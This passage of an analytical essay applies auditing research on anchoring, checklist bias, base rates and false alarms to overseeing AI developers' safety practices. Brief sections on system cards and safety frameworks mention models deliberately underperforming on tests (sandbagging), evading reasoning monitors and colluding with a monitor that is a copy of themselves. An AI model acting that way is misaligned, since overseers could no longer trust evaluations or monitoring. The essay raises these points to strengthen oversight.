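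The director could also read the page on testing first, write down a rating, and then read the rest of the file, which would leave a record of how far the later material changed the judgement. If the rating fell from 7 to 6, the director would have to name the fact that justified the change. Alternatively, a member of the committee's staff could extract the facts that bear on the ten warning signs and pass only those to the director. Wood proposed a similar separation between the person who gathers the facts and the person who rates them, but did not test it. Using a staff member works only if that person can recognise what matters, and it is safer if they do not report to the managers who wrote the file.

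## Anchoring, omitted signs and false reassurance

Even after removing the padding from a file, a director may stay too close to last year's rating, forget dangers that nobody put on the list, or relax because a form is complete. These errors have different causes and need different precautions, though people often call them all anchoring. Strictly, anchoring means starting from a value and adjusting it too little.

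### Staying too close to a starting number

Joyce and Biddle (1981), in *Anchoring and Adjustment in Probabilistic Inference in Auditing*, studied whether a number in a question could shift auditors' estimates of how common fraud is. They asked some auditors whether significant executive fraud occurred at more than 10 in every 1,000 companies audited by the largest accounting firms, then asked for the auditors' own estimates. Other auditors got the same questions with 200 in place of 10. According to Collins, in *Heuristics in corporate decision making*, auditors shown 10 gave estimates about a third as large as those of auditors shown 200.

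Bazerman, in *Judgment and Decision Making*, describes a classroom version in which people given the low number, 10, made estimates about half as large as those given 200. Most people thought 10 was too low and 200 too high, so they adjusted away from the number, but not far enough. Most also denied that the number had affected them, so an overseer who feels uninfluenced by an old rating may be wrong.

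Nobody knows the true rate of fraud, so the auditors had little else to base their estimates on. A director with detailed evidence about one developer might anchor less. But later studies found signs of anchoring in tasks closer to ordinary audit work. Kinney and Uecker observed it when auditors judged whether a client's figures looked reasonable and when they used a sample of records to judge whether controls were working. *Anchoring and adjustment effects on audit judgments*, an experiment with 85 Swiss auditors, also found it, though its tasks were simple. *Archival Evidence on Bias in Auditors’ Assessment of Client Risk*, a 2016 conference paper, reports anchoring in auditors' assessments of real clients, after accounting for the clients' actual risk.

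The starting value can also be negative. Morris (1993), in *Analysis of Auditors’ Perceptions and Over‐reliance on Negative Information*, found that auditors began with a negative view and gave too much weight to bad news, while students did not begin with that view.

These studies are fairly good evidence that auditors anchor, but they don't show that fraud checklists cause anchoring, because they did not compare auditors with and without a checklist. Pincus, Asare and Wright, and Wood did make that comparison, but they did not vary a starting value, so anchoring is only one possible explanation for the lower ratings they sometimes found. A checklist could plausibly cause anchoring if it came with last year's answers already filled in.

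### Last year's safety rating

Last year's rating is more useful than the arbitrary numbers in Joyce and Biddle's experiment, because a developer that was careful last year is probably still fairly careful. But giving the old rating too much weight is a mistake, and it does the most damage when the developer's practices get worse slowly.

Suppose the evidence supports a risk rating of 3 out of 10 this year and one point more in each of the next four years. A director who moves the old rating halfway towards the evidence each year will reach 6.1 when the evidence supports 7. One who moves it a quarter of the way will reach 4.9, about two years behind. Both directors will seem to be responding to the growing risk because they raise their ratings every year.

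Kinney and Uecker's results suggest that auditors should form an expectation of a figure before they look at the one the client recorded. A director could likewise rate this year's evidence first, then look up last year's rating and explain any difference. The director can still consult facts from earlier years, such as the number of testing days, while rating.

An auditor who hasn't rated a company before could still anchor on a public rating, such as the C that the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI in July.

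### Causes missing from a diagram

People can overlook something that is not on a list even when they are given no starting number. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault trees*, studied this with a fault tree for a car that fails to start. A fault tree is a diagram that divides a failure into groups of possible causes, called branches.

The researchers later described the experiment in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). One group of students saw a tree with six branches and a seventh category called "all other problems". Two more groups saw trees from which the researchers had removed three branches. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged in each category. The average answers were:

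| Cause | Full tree (93 students) | Starting system, ignition and mischief removed (29) | Battery, fuel and engine removed (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26 | 43 | – |
| Starting system | 20 | – | 36 |
| Fuel system | 19 | 31 | – |
| Ignition system | 14 | – | 34 |
| Engine | 8 | 12 | – |
| Mischief | 5 | – | 7 |
| All other problems | 8 | 14 | 23 |
| What "all other" should have been | – | 47 | 61 |

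Cars still fail for reasons that have been removed from the diagram, so the students should have counted those failures under "all other problems". Instead, they assigned most of them to the branches that were still visible. The number attributed to batteries, for example, rose from 26 to 43. This happened although the instructions said that the categories probably did not cover everything. A line for "other concerns" at the bottom of a checklist is therefore unlikely to be enough.

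The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience. When the tree omitted the starting system, ignition and mischief, the mechanics put 22 failures under "all other", compared with the 44 expected from the answers of mechanics who saw the full tree. Slovic and colleagues considered them almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. But the mechanics moved about two-fifths of the failures from the omitted branches into "all other", while students with the same shortened tree moved about a sixth. Expertise may help somewhat, although only 29 mechanics took part.

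In a second study with ordinary participants, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely overall to fail to start. This may be the more worrying result for an overseer, because an incomplete list could lead them to underestimate the total danger as well as misjudge where it lies.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested several explanations. The main one was that people do not easily think of causes missing from the diagram. Unclear categories made the problem worse. For instance, someone whose diagram has no branch for mischief could reasonably count a stolen battery as a battery problem. Some of the shift in the table may therefore be sensible reclassification.

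The way a list divides its subject can also affect how much weight readers give each part. Fischhoff and colleagues found that a branch seemed more important when they split it into two. A safety checklist with five items on cyberattacks and one on biological weapons might therefore make cyberattacks seem more important than the evidence justifies.

Seow (2011) tested computerised decision aids for work on internal controls in *The effects of decision aid structural restrictiveness on decision-making outcomes*. A design that gave users less freedom in how they worked made them worse at identifying items the aid did not list. An electronic checklist that forces an overseer through its items in a fixed order could have the same drawback.

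### Dangers missing from a safety framework

Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that lists of warning signs for advanced AI will always be incomplete. Their essay is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that attributes the views in the series to the named authors. The three writers expect superhuman AI to end in disaster, but argue that people who don't share that expectation can still see the gaps in developers' plans.

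Their argument begins with how people make such a list. Experts imagine ways AI could cause a catastrophe and work out the early signs of each. They will think of only some of the dangers, and their tests will miss some of the signs. A system that surpasses people in new ways may also cause harm by a route nobody could have foreseen.

Collman and colleagues add that the dangers people can describe are not a representative sample of all dangers. A model's abilities also tend to improve together. A model that has reached a listed danger level may therefore have reached unlisted ones too, and safeguards designed for the listed danger may do nothing about them.

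Collman and colleagues give persuasion as one example. In its March 2025 safety framework, Anthropic recognised that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but left persuasion out of its commitments because it was not yet well enough understood. Anthropic also promised a compelling case that no danger left out of its evaluations posed a substantial risk. Collman and colleagues consider extreme persuasive ability an obvious counterexample. They reviewed frameworks dated between December 2023 and March 2025, and Anthropic has since replaced its own.

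The example shows that a developer can leave out a danger it knows about. It is weaker evidence that lists must be incomplete, because Anthropic disclosed the omission and a director could have added persuasion to the list that day. The general argument is still convincing, because a list cannot include dangers nobody has imagined, and nobody can show that a list covers every danger from a technology whose abilities are still growing.

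Collman and colleagues want developers to estimate the total risk, including from dangers they have not identified. The fault-tree experiments suggest that such estimates would often be too low, because people gave too little weight to "all other problems" even for something as familiar as a car. A written estimate would still be easier to challenge than an unstated assumption that the remaining risk is negligible.

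Signs about a developer's conduct are less vulnerable to this problem than lists of dangers. When a developer cuts its testing time, it is less likely to discover any danger, including one missing from its framework. But a list of conduct signs has gaps too. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework proposed automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning to detect deception. Collman and colleagues object that a more capable model could evade a simpler monitor, while a monitor that is a copy of the same model might collude with it. If either happened, all ten signs in the working list could be absent.

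If the framework covers only biological weapons and cyberattacks, for example, a director can look for omissions by asking which test would reveal that a model had become dangerously persuasive, and who would receive the result. If there is no such test, the director should record persuasion as not assessed rather than as low risk.

### Reassurance from a completed checklist

A checklist can also reassure people about matters it doesn't cover. Van Rinsum, Maas and Stolker (2013) tested this in *Disclosure Checklists and Bias in Audit Judgments* with 55 auditors from two Dutch offices of a Big Four firm, one of the four largest accounting networks. The auditors, who had about five years of experience on average, judged two examples of aggressive accounting, which stretches the rules without clearly breaking them.

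In one case, a patent that a company had bought lost value. Managers chose the lower of two valuations, €9 million instead of €11 million, which increased the year's loss on the patent from €1 million to €3 million. They had already missed their bonus target, and taking a larger loss now can make later profits look better.

In the other case, a company building a terminal was struggling to meet the conditions of a bank loan. It had recorded no profit on the project in 2009 because it could not reliably estimate the outcome. In 2010 it decided it could, and recorded €33.75 million of revenue against €22.5 million of costs. Yet costs in the first two years had been higher than planned, and a court had provisionally allowed a €5 million claim against the company.

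About half of the auditors completed a disclosure checklist before judging each case. Its 14 items for the patent case and 11 for the terminal case covered disclosures such as the size of the loss and the method for calculating revenue. The accounts disclosed every relevant item. But a company can fully disclose a questionable method, so the checklist did not show whether the method was acceptable.

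The researchers also varied who had hired the auditor. Some auditors read that they were working for the company's management, and others that they were working for an independent audit committee. All of them rated how acceptable the accounting was, from 0 for fully unacceptable to 10 for fully acceptable. The average ratings were:

| Who hired the auditor | Case | No checklist | With checklist | Increase |
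|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Patent | 3.77 | 6.93 | 3.16 |
| Management | Terminal | 3.69 | 6.57 | 2.88 |
| Audit committee | Patent | 4.67 | 5.46 | 0.79 |
| Audit committee | Terminal | 4.67 | 4.92 | 0.25 |

In both cases, auditors with the checklist were significantly more willing to accept the accounting, and the effect was significantly larger when management was the client. If the type of client made no difference to the effect, a gap this large between the two client types would occur only about 2 percent of the time in each case. For auditors working for the audit committee, the increases were small, and a rough calculation from the published averages suggests they could be due to chance.

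Working for management did not by itself make auditors lenient, since those who did so without the checklist gave the lowest ratings of all. Van Rinsum and colleagues suggest that a satisfactory checklist gives auditors a justification for the conclusion their client would prefer. The 2018 published version, *Disclosure Checklists and Auditors’ Judgments of Aggressive Accounting*, emphasises this explanation, attributing the effect to a less critical state of mind that leaves auditors more open to bias in favour of the client, particularly when management appoints them.

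Two details make the explanation less certain. The auditors who used the checklist often marked items as missing by mistake, averaging two or three per case. If a complete list reassured them, those who marked more items as missing should have been less accepting, but the researchers found no such correlation. Filling in the form may have affected them more than the result did. Auditors with the checklist also didn't report looking at the accounts significantly less critically than the others, so they may not have noticed any change in their own attitude.

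The experiment had only 13 to 15 auditors in each group, all from one firm. The cases were deliberately ambiguous, so a higher rating was not necessarily wrong. But the checklist gave auditors no good reason to raise their ratings, and similar results in two quite different cases make chance a less likely explanation. The experiment is good evidence that an irrelevant form can reassure auditors. It is only indirect evidence about fraud checklists, because the absence of genuine warning signs should reassure an auditor to some extent.

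### Rating each part of the fraud triangle separately

Regulators and auditors worry that when managers seem honest, auditors pay too little attention to strong incentives or easy opportunities for fraud. One proposed remedy is to rate each area separately, so that a good impression in one doesn't affect the others. Wilks and Zimbelman (2004) tested this remedy in *Decomposition of Fraud-Risk Assessments and Auditors' Sensitivity to Fraud Cues*.

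In one experiment, 52 audit managers assessed the risk of fraud in a case. Some rated attitude, opportunity and incentive separately before giving an overall rating, and the others gave only the overall rating. When the attitude of the client's managers suggested a low risk of fraud, the auditors who gave separate ratings responded more to the facts about incentives and opportunities than the others did, but only if those facts also suggested low risk. When the facts suggested high risk, both groups responded to them equally.

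Separate ratings therefore made a difference where the risk of fraud was lowest. They might save an audit firm unnecessary work on a safe client, but this experiment gives no reason to expect that they would help auditors catch more frauds by managers who seem honest.

Splitting a risk judgement into parts can even make auditors less concerned. Auditing standards recommend assessing a risk's likelihood and the size of its effect separately. *How Fraud Risk Decomposition Affects Auditors' Fraud Risk Assessments* (Simon, Smith and Zimbelman, 2020) reports that auditors who did this worried less about high-risk fraud schemes than those who made a single overall judgement. Experiments outside auditing had the same result.

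A board committee could still rate a developer's commercial pressure, weak controls and attitude to safety separately, because the ratings would show where directors disagree. But it should not assume that this will prevent false reassurance. A rule requiring further questions whenever any one of the three is rated high-risk would address that problem more directly, since good ratings on the others could not cancel it.

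### Reading a complete system card

A system card can reassure an overseer in the same way as the accounts in the Dutch experiment. Suppose a director uses a form to check whether the card describes tests for biological and cyber risks, their results and the safeguards. The director can tick every box even if the tests were too easy or the safeguards barely work, because the ticks show only that the developer wrote about each subject.

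Collman and colleagues point out that a test shows only the least a model can do. A model that fails a set of hacking tasks may still succeed with better instructions, further training or additional software. It may also have deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. A card that reports every result accurately can therefore still leave readers too confident that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The form should record how hard the testers tried to make the model succeed and what they would have expected to see if it were dangerous, as well as whether the test took place.

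An audit experiment suggests that overseers should do some of their own work before they read the card. In *Do Client-Prepared Internal Control Documentation and Business Process Flowcharts Help or Hinder*, Bierstaker, Hunton and Thibodeau (2009) asked 395 experienced auditors to identify controls missing from a client's business process. Some got a table of controls that the client had filled in, and others got a blank one. Some in each group also got a flowchart of the process.

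Auditors with both the blank table and the flowchart found significantly more missing controls than the other three groups, which did not differ from one another. The blank table did not help auditors who lacked an independent description of the process. Bierstaker and colleagues recommend that auditors finish their own evaluation of the controls before reading the client's version.

For an AI developer, the equivalent of the flowchart would be a plain description of how a model gets from training to release, including who can use it inside the company before then. Before reading the system card, an auditor could mark where tests, approvals and security checks ought to be. An auditor who expected a check before employees began using the model would more easily notice if the card described only tests before public release.

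Who fills in the form may also matter. Kopp and Bierstaker (2006), in *Auditors’ memory of internal control information*, found that audit seniors who completed a questionnaire about a client's controls remembered significantly more than seniors who reviewed one completed by someone else. Their risk assessments were also similar to those of more experienced managers.

Having one person gather the facts and another rate them might protect the rating from irrelevant material, but a director who receives only a completed form may remember less of the evidence and notice fewer gaps. As a compromise, a staff member could remove the irrelevant material, and the director could then complete the form from the remaining testing records.

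## False alarms and the arithmetic of rare events

After marking every sign carefully, an overseer still has to work out how likely a flagged company is to be in trouble. That depends on the base rate as well as the checklist. People tend to forget the base rate, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026), a paper on errors in automatically labelled data, cites Bar-Hillel's 1980 work on this fallacy.

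### From a flag to a probability

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged company is bad:

P(bad | flag) = d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b))

Here d is the detection rate, f is the false-alarm rate and b is the base rate. The top line is the share of all companies that are both bad and flagged, and the bottom line is the share that are flagged, whether bad or sound.

Take a checklist that flags 70 percent of bad companies and 20 percent of sound ones. Among 1,000 companies, the results would be:

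| | Base rate of 3% | Base rate of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Bad companies flagged | 21 of 30 | 210 of 300 |
| Sound companies flagged | 194 of 970 | 140 of 700 |
| Chance that a flagged company is bad | 21 of 215 (10%) | 210 of 350 (60%) |
| Chance that an unflagged company is bad | 9 of 785 (1%) | 90 of 650 (14%) |

The checklist is the same in both columns. Where trouble is rare, nine in ten flags are false because there are so many sound companies to flag by mistake, but a flag still more than triples the chance of trouble, from 3 percent to 10 percent. Where trouble is common, the last row matters more, since one in seven unflagged companies has trouble.

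A quicker way to calculate this is to divide the detection rate by the false-alarm rate, which gives 3.5, and multiply the odds of trouble by that number after a flag. Odds of 3 to 97 become 10.5 to 97, which is again a probability of about 10 percent. A recent change of auditors has a ratio of about 2.2, so it would raise a 3 percent chance of fraud to about 6 percent. About 70 percent of the companies flagged by Skousen's best formula were fraudulent in a sample where half the companies were, but at a base rate of 3 percent that share would fall to about 7 percent.

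### Thirty signs, and signs with one cause

The longer a checklist is, the more likely a sound company is to show at least one warning sign. Suppose a list has 30 independent signs, each present at 5 percent of sound companies. The chance that a sound company shows none of them is 0.95³⁰, or about 21 percent. An overseer who investigates whenever any sign appears would therefore investigate about 79 percent of sound companies, even though each sign looks accurate by itself. Waiting for four signs would cut that to about 6 percent, but the overseer would then miss every bad company with three or fewer.

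Repeating the checklist has a similar effect. If an overseer completed a checklist every quarter, with a 20 percent false-alarm rate and independent results each time, 59 percent of sound companies would be flagged at least once in a year.

In practice, warning signs are seldom independent. Resignations of evaluators, shorter testing and a late system card, for example, may share a cause. Suppose each of these signs appears at 30 percent of bad developers and 10 percent of sound ones, so that each triples the odds that a developer is bad. If 3 percent of developers are bad, one sign raises the probability to 8 percent. Three independent signs would multiply the odds by 27 and raise the probability to 46 percent. But if the three signs always appear together, the second and third add no information, and the probability stays at 8 percent.

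Most linked signs fall somewhere in between, and without data an overseer can't tell where. The simplest precaution is to group signs that could share a cause and count each group once. If linked signs are counted separately, false alarms may be fewer but more persuasive. If the 30 signs came in ten groups of three that always appeared together, only 40 percent of sound companies would show any sign, but each of those would show at least three.

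### The M-score and the F-score

The M-score, from Beneish (1999), *The Detection of Earnings Manipulation*, is one of the best-known formulas for detecting fraud in published accounts. It is a weighted sum of eight measures. Seven, such as sales growth and the change in how long customers take to pay, compare this year with last year. The eighth shows how much of the reported profit is not backed by cash. A company that scores above −1.78 counts as a likely manipulator. On companies that Beneish had not used to build the formula, it missed 50 percent of the manipulators and wrongly flagged 7.2 percent of the others, according to the CFA Institute's *Detecting Earnings Manipulation and Fraud* (2013).

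The M-score has correctly flagged some famous frauds, including Enron, but even a correct flag can come with a low probability. *Perspectives on Fraud Prediction Research* (Beneish, 2023) gives an estimated chance of manipulation of only 12 percent for Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in 2020, based on its 2017 figures. The same slides list two misses, WorldCom at 0.4 percent and the British contractor Carillion at 1.7 percent.

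The formula can also stop detecting a long-running fraud. Satyam, an Indian outsourcing company, admitted in January 2009 that it had inflated its profits for years. The estimated probability that it was manipulating its accounts was 76 percent based on the 2007 figures but 3 percent based on those for 2008, just below the cut-off. Most of the formula compares one year with the one before, so a company whose false figures follow a steady pattern can look normal.

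Dechow and colleagues (2011), in *Predicting Material Accounting Misstatements*, built the F-score from US company accounts for 1979 to 2002. They counted a company's accounts for a year as misstated if the SEC later took enforcement action over them, which happened in 0.37 percent of cases. The F-score is a company's estimated probability of misstatement divided by that average, so a score of 1 means average risk. Enron scored 2.76 in 2000, nearly three times the average, but its estimated probability of misstatement was only 1 percent.

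The results for the version that uses only financial statements, and for a later test of a version that also uses share prices and other data, were:

| Cut-off | Bad years flagged | Other years flagged | Flags per bad year found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial statements, F-score above 1 | 339 of 494 (69%) | 48,282 of 132,967 (36%) | 143 |
| Financial statements, F-score above 2.45 | 93 of 494 (19%) | 6,665 of 132,967 (5%) | 73 |
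| Fuller version, F-score above 1, tested on 1999–2002 | 79 of 107 (74%) | 6,778 of 17,676 (38%) | 87 |

The stricter cut-off halves the number of flags for each bad year found, but it misses four bad years in five. The last row is encouraging because the researchers built that formula on earlier years, and its error rates barely changed on later ones. That row has fewer flags for each bad year found mostly because bad years were more common in the later period.

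Some of the false alarms may also be useful. Companies that the SEC later acted against had an average F-score of about 1.5 in the three years before the misstatement. Dechow and colleagues suggest that managers at these companies had first stretched the rules without breaking them, and that many of the other flagged companies may have been doing the same. An overseer might well want to know about such behavior, even if it never became fraud.

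Newer formulas have not solved the problem. In *The Cost of Fraud Prediction Errors*, Beneish and Vorst (2021) compared seven formulas, including the M-score, and found that even the best produced more than 100 false flags for each correct one. At the F-score's base rate, the M-score's original error rates would imply only about 39 false flags for each correct one, so the M-score probably did worse on their data than in its first test.

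### How much fraud goes undetected

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, to estimate how much undetected fraud is missing from these counts. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large US public companies. After the Enron scandal, those companies had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors examined them more closely.

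The researchers assumed that Andersen's clients had committed fraud about as often as other companies before the scandal. Earlier comparisons of audit quality support this assumption. If so, the extra fraud that came to light at those clients would normally have stayed hidden. For example, if investigators exposed old frauds at 3 percent of former Andersen clients but only 1 percent of other companies, normal scrutiny would be catching at most a third of frauds, and possibly less, because even the closer scrutiny may have missed some.

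The researchers' best estimate was a third, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 24 to 45 percent. They also estimated that 10 percent of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with an interval from 7 to 14 percent. These are alleged frauds, since the companies settled out of court. Closer scrutiny could also have produced more unfounded accusations, in which case less fraud is hidden than they estimated.

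Most of the F-score's flags would still be false alarms after allowing for undetected fraud. The estimated detection rate is 52 percent for the kind of SEC case that Dechow and colleagues counted. If the formula flagged hidden cases as often as known ones, its 48,621 flags at the lower cut-off would include about 650 bad years, or one in 75, instead of 339.

The definition of a bad case makes a much bigger difference. The base rate is 0.37 percent for SEC enforcement cases and 10 percent for alleged securities fraud. Dyck and colleagues estimate that it is 41 percent for companies that misreport their accounts in any way beyond clerical error. An overseer of an AI developer also has to choose what counts as a bad case. Releasing a model without a required safeguard is presumably rarer than testing it a little less thoroughly than the last one, so the same flag could be weak evidence of a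 missing safeguard and fairly strong evidence of less thorough testing.

### Why auditors become reluctant to raise alarms

*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) describes alarm fatigue, in which people who have seen too many false alarms start to ignore real ones.

Auditors have a further reason to keep quiet. In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016) asked supervisors to evaluate a staff member who had followed up a suspicious inconsistency. The staff member's judgement and actions were the same whatever the follow-up found. Supervisors rewarded staff who found a misstatement and gave significantly lower evaluations to those who found an innocent explanation. The International Federation of Accountants' *Research Insights* on auditor scepticism reports that this happened even when the supervisor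 had approved the extra work.

If one flag in ten is correct, an auditor who properly investigates every flag can expect nine investigations that find nothing for each one that finds a problem. The penalty for finding nothing also seems hard to remove. Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) found it again when they replicated *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, and their attempt to reduce it failed. According to NC State's *Encouraging skepticism in auditors* (2021), which reports three later experiments, rewarding people for justified suspicion that finds nothing can help in the right circumstances but can also backfire.

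Auditors may have learned this lesson. Hobson, Mayew and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Experienced Auditors' Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives*, tested 31 auditors with an average of 24 years' experience. Each judged four companies from their financial statements and a few minutes of the chief executive answering analysts' questions. About half of the companies later restated their accounts in circumstances linked to fraud, an investigation or a lawsuit. The auditors correctly judged 83 percent of the honest companies but only 43 percent of the fraudulent ones.

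Some of the auditors had first read a short note saying that people who lie often feel uncomfortable, and that this discomfort can help reveal deception. They were right about 70 percent of the fraudulent companies and 72 percent of the honest ones. The fall from 83 percent to 72 percent for the honest companies was not statistically significant, but the sample was small.

The note raised the detection rate from 43 to 70 percent and the false-alarm rate from 17 to 28 percent, so the ratio of the two stayed at about 2.5. By Bayes' rule, this means that accusations from auditors who had read the note were no more reliable than accusations from those who hadn't, but the auditors with the note caught many more of the frauds.

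Hobson and colleagues think that experienced auditors learn to avoid false accusations because these are costly and finding fraud brings little reward. The experiment's results fit that explanation, but it did not test how the auditors acquired the habit. Mark Peecher, one of the researchers, told the University of Illinois that audit students who got the same note did no better than chance, so the note seems to help experienced auditors use an ability they already have.

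Some reluctance to accuse is sensible where fraud is rare, since most accusations would be wrong. The same reluctance serves overseers poorly when half the companies in a group are fraudulent, or when missing a danger would do great harm. Either may be true of an AI developer, so overseers can't safely rely on their instincts from ordinary audits.

### Counting departures from a safety team

People leave safety teams for many innocent reasons, and how often this sign gives a false alarm depends on how the overseer defines it. Imagine a team of 50. At a sound developer, each member has a 10 percent chance of leaving in a year, and at a developer where safety practice is declining, 30 percent. The base rate of decline is 10 percent. If people decide independently, the figures for one quarter are:

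| Sign | Sound developer | Declining developer | Chance of decline, given the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one person leaves | 73% | 99% | 13% |
| At least five people leave | 1% | 43% | 83% |

The first sign is almost useless, because someone leaves a healthy team of this size in most quarters. The second looks excellent, but that depends heavily on the assumption that people leave independently of one another. A rival may hire a whole group at once, or several people may wait for the same share award and then leave. If innocent events like these led five people to leave in one quarter out of ten at both kinds of developer, the 83 percent would fall to about 33 percent.

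An overseer should therefore compare the number of departures with the team's normal turnover and ask whether the people left together for a reason unrelated to safety. A single public resignation with a detailed criticism is a different kind of evidence, valuable for what the person reports, which the overseer can check.

### Six developers are too few to measure false alarms

All the figures for AI developers so far are invented. The six signatories to the White House accord are too few to give a precise false-alarm rate, even if everyone agreed that all six were sound. If a checklist with a true false-alarm rate of f were applied to all six, the chance that it would flag none of them is (1 − f)⁶. That chance falls to 5 percent when f is about 39 percent, so after six clear results the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 39 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

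Uncertainty about the false-alarm rate makes every flag harder to interpret. With a detection rate of 70 percent and a base rate of 30 percent, a flagged developer would certainly have unsafe practices if the checklist never gave a false alarm. If the false-alarm rate were 39 percent, the chance would be 43 percent. If the checklist were tested on 15 sound developers and flagged none, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate would fall to about 18 percent. Lowering it to 5 percent would take 59 sound developers with no flags.

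The base rate of declining safety practice among AI developers is also unknown, and fraud figures are no substitute because commercial pressure could make such decline far more common than fraud. A director could write down a plausible range for the base rate before looking at the signs. If the range were 10 to 40 percent, a flag from the checklist in the first example would put the chance of trouble between 28 and 70 percent. A director who would investigate at either 28 or 70 percent doesn't need a more exact base rate.

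### When a miss justifies many false alarms

Whether to investigate depends on what a miss would cost. If an investigation always finds the problem in time, it is worth doing when

P(bad | flag) × cost of a miss > cost of the investigation

If the chance of trouble is 10 percent, an investigation is worthwhile only if a miss would cost more than ten times as much as investigating. At the F-score's lower cut-off, where one in 143 flagged years was bad, a miss would have to cost more than 143 times as much. Dechow and colleagues suggest that auditors should investigate every company once the ratio passes 250, but that figure averages flagged and unflagged companies. Only one in 547 unflagged years was bad, so investigating those is worthwhile only if the ratio is above 547.

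The M-score's cut-off reflects an investor's costs. The CFA Institute explains that manipulators lose about 40 percent of their value in the quarter when their manipulation comes to light, while an innocent company earns about 2 percent in a quarter. An investor loses much less by avoiding an innocent company than by holding a manipulator, so it makes sense to avoid a company even when the probability that it is manipulating its earnings is only about 4 percent.

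An auditor who is warned about a company has to do more than avoid its shares. Beneish's slides put an auditor's average benefit from catching a fraud at $156 million and the average cost of a false flag at $1.2 million, so an auditor would break even at 130 false flags for each fraud caught. But a formula that detected 70 percent of frauds and flagged 40 percent of sound companies would have caught about 217 frauds between 1979 and 2016 and raised about 54,400 false flags, or 251 for each fraud caught. The benefit would have totaled about $34 billion and the cost about $65 billion.

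The averages also depend on a few very large frauds. The median benefit was $6.5 million and the median cost was $0.3 million, which would justify only about 22 false flags for each typical fraud. Beneish told the Kelley School of Business that lawyers at audit firms had long resisted such formulas because false flags might lead to lawsuits.

Beneish and Vorst concluded that all seven formulas were too costly for auditors, but that several were worthwhile for regulators, who can limit how many investigations they open. For investors, only the M-score and a strict version of the F-score were worth the cost. Beneish invented the M-score, so that part of the comparison deserves an independent check. Ranking companies and investigating only the riskiest 1 percent also limits the cost. A fraud prediction study described on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2020) took this approach.

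When overseers miss an unsafe practice at an AI developer, much of the harm could fall on the public, while the developer bears the losses from a delayed launch. A director who counted only the company's losses would investigate too seldom. Nobody has reliable estimates of the harm or the losses, but the burden of the first response is easier to control. Asking to see the test records might take a day, while postponing a release could take weeks.

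An inexpensive second check can therefore considerably reduce the share of flagged companies that are false alarms. In the first example, with a base rate of 3 percent, the checklist flagged 21 bad companies and 194 sound ones. Suppose a second check confirms 90 percent of the bad ones and wrongly confirms 10 percent of the sound ones. About 19 of each remain, so a company flagged twice has about a 49 percent chance of being bad, compared with 10 percent for a company flagged once.

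If the second check costs one unit and a full investigation costs 50, investigating all 215 flagged companies would cost 10,750 units, or about 512 for each bad company found. Checking all 215 first and fully investigating only the 38 that remain would cost about 2,130 units, or 113 for each bad company found. However, the second check would wrongly clear about two of the 21 bad companies. An overseer could offset some of these misses by making the first checklist more sensitive, since its false alarms would now cost little to clear up.

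The calculation assumes that the second check's errors are independent of the first's. If a manager's summary shows that testing got shorter, asking the same manager for an explanation adds little. The evaluation team's own records of which tests it ran, and when, are a better second check.

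## How management can game a checklist

Managers can read a checklist and prepare for it, so its detection rate can change, whereas the false-alarm calculation assumes a fixed rate, as for a medical test. Managers game an indicator by changing what it shows without changing the underlying condition. For example, a developer that publishes a thin system card on the promised date removes a warning sign without testing its model any better.

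People who set up fraud-detection software have the same problem. *Configuration of Detection Software* contrasts decision theory, which assumes that fraudsters do not react to how a company sets up the software, with game theory, which assumes that they do.

Gaming makes a clean result less reassuring. In the earlier example, 30 percent of companies are bad, and the checklist flags 70 percent of those and 20 percent of the sound ones. About one in seven unflagged companies is bad. If half of the bad companies learn to look like sound ones, the detection rate falls to 45 percent, and nearly one in four unflagged companies is bad. The overseer would also see fewer flags and might conclude that practices had improved.

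### Anticipating management's response

Wilks and Zimbelman (2004), in *Using Game Theory and Strategic Reasoning Concepts to Prevent and Detect Fraud*, review research on how auditors can allow for managers' reactions when they assess risk, plan tests and carry them out. According to Dassiou and Glycopantis (2019), in *The importance of reputation in the auditing of companies*, they use "zero-order reasoning" for considering only the conditions that affect oneself. Higher-order reasoning takes the other side's behaviour into account. University of Alabama's *Auditors Can Prevent Fraud Just by Tipping Their Hand* defines three levels, which would work like this for an auditor checking how long a developer tested its model:

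- **Zero-order:** the auditor follows the standard procedure, and reads the number of testing days in the managers' summary.
- **First-order:** the auditor considers how managers might manipulate the figure. They could count days when nobody ran a test, so the auditor asks for the team's calendar.
- **Second-order:** the auditor also considers how managers will react to the audit. They may have tidied the calendar because the auditor asked for it last year, so this time the auditor asks for the computer logs of the test runs.

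Dassiou and Glycopantis think it reasonable to assume that an audit does not affect honest mistakes, but naive to assume the same of fraud. An unnoticed decline in safety practice is closer to a mistake. Managers have a reason to game the checklist once they know about the decline, or if a good result would bring them a bonus or a launch date.

An invented inspection game shows why predictable checks invite concealment. Suppose a developer's safety process has ten parts, and the overseer has time to check three before each release. In each part, managers gain 2 units if they cut a corner and nobody checks, lose 8 if the overseer catches them, and get 0 if they do the work properly. The overseer could plan the three checks in several ways:

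| Plan | Chance that the overseer checks a part | Managers' average gain from cutting a corner there |
|---|---|---|
| The same three parts every time | 100% for three parts, 0% for seven | −8 in the three, +2 in each of the seven |
| Three parts at random | 30% for every part | 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 8 = −1 |
| The most dangerous part every time, and two of the other nine at random | 100% for one part, 22% for the others | −8 in the one, about −0.2 in each of the others |

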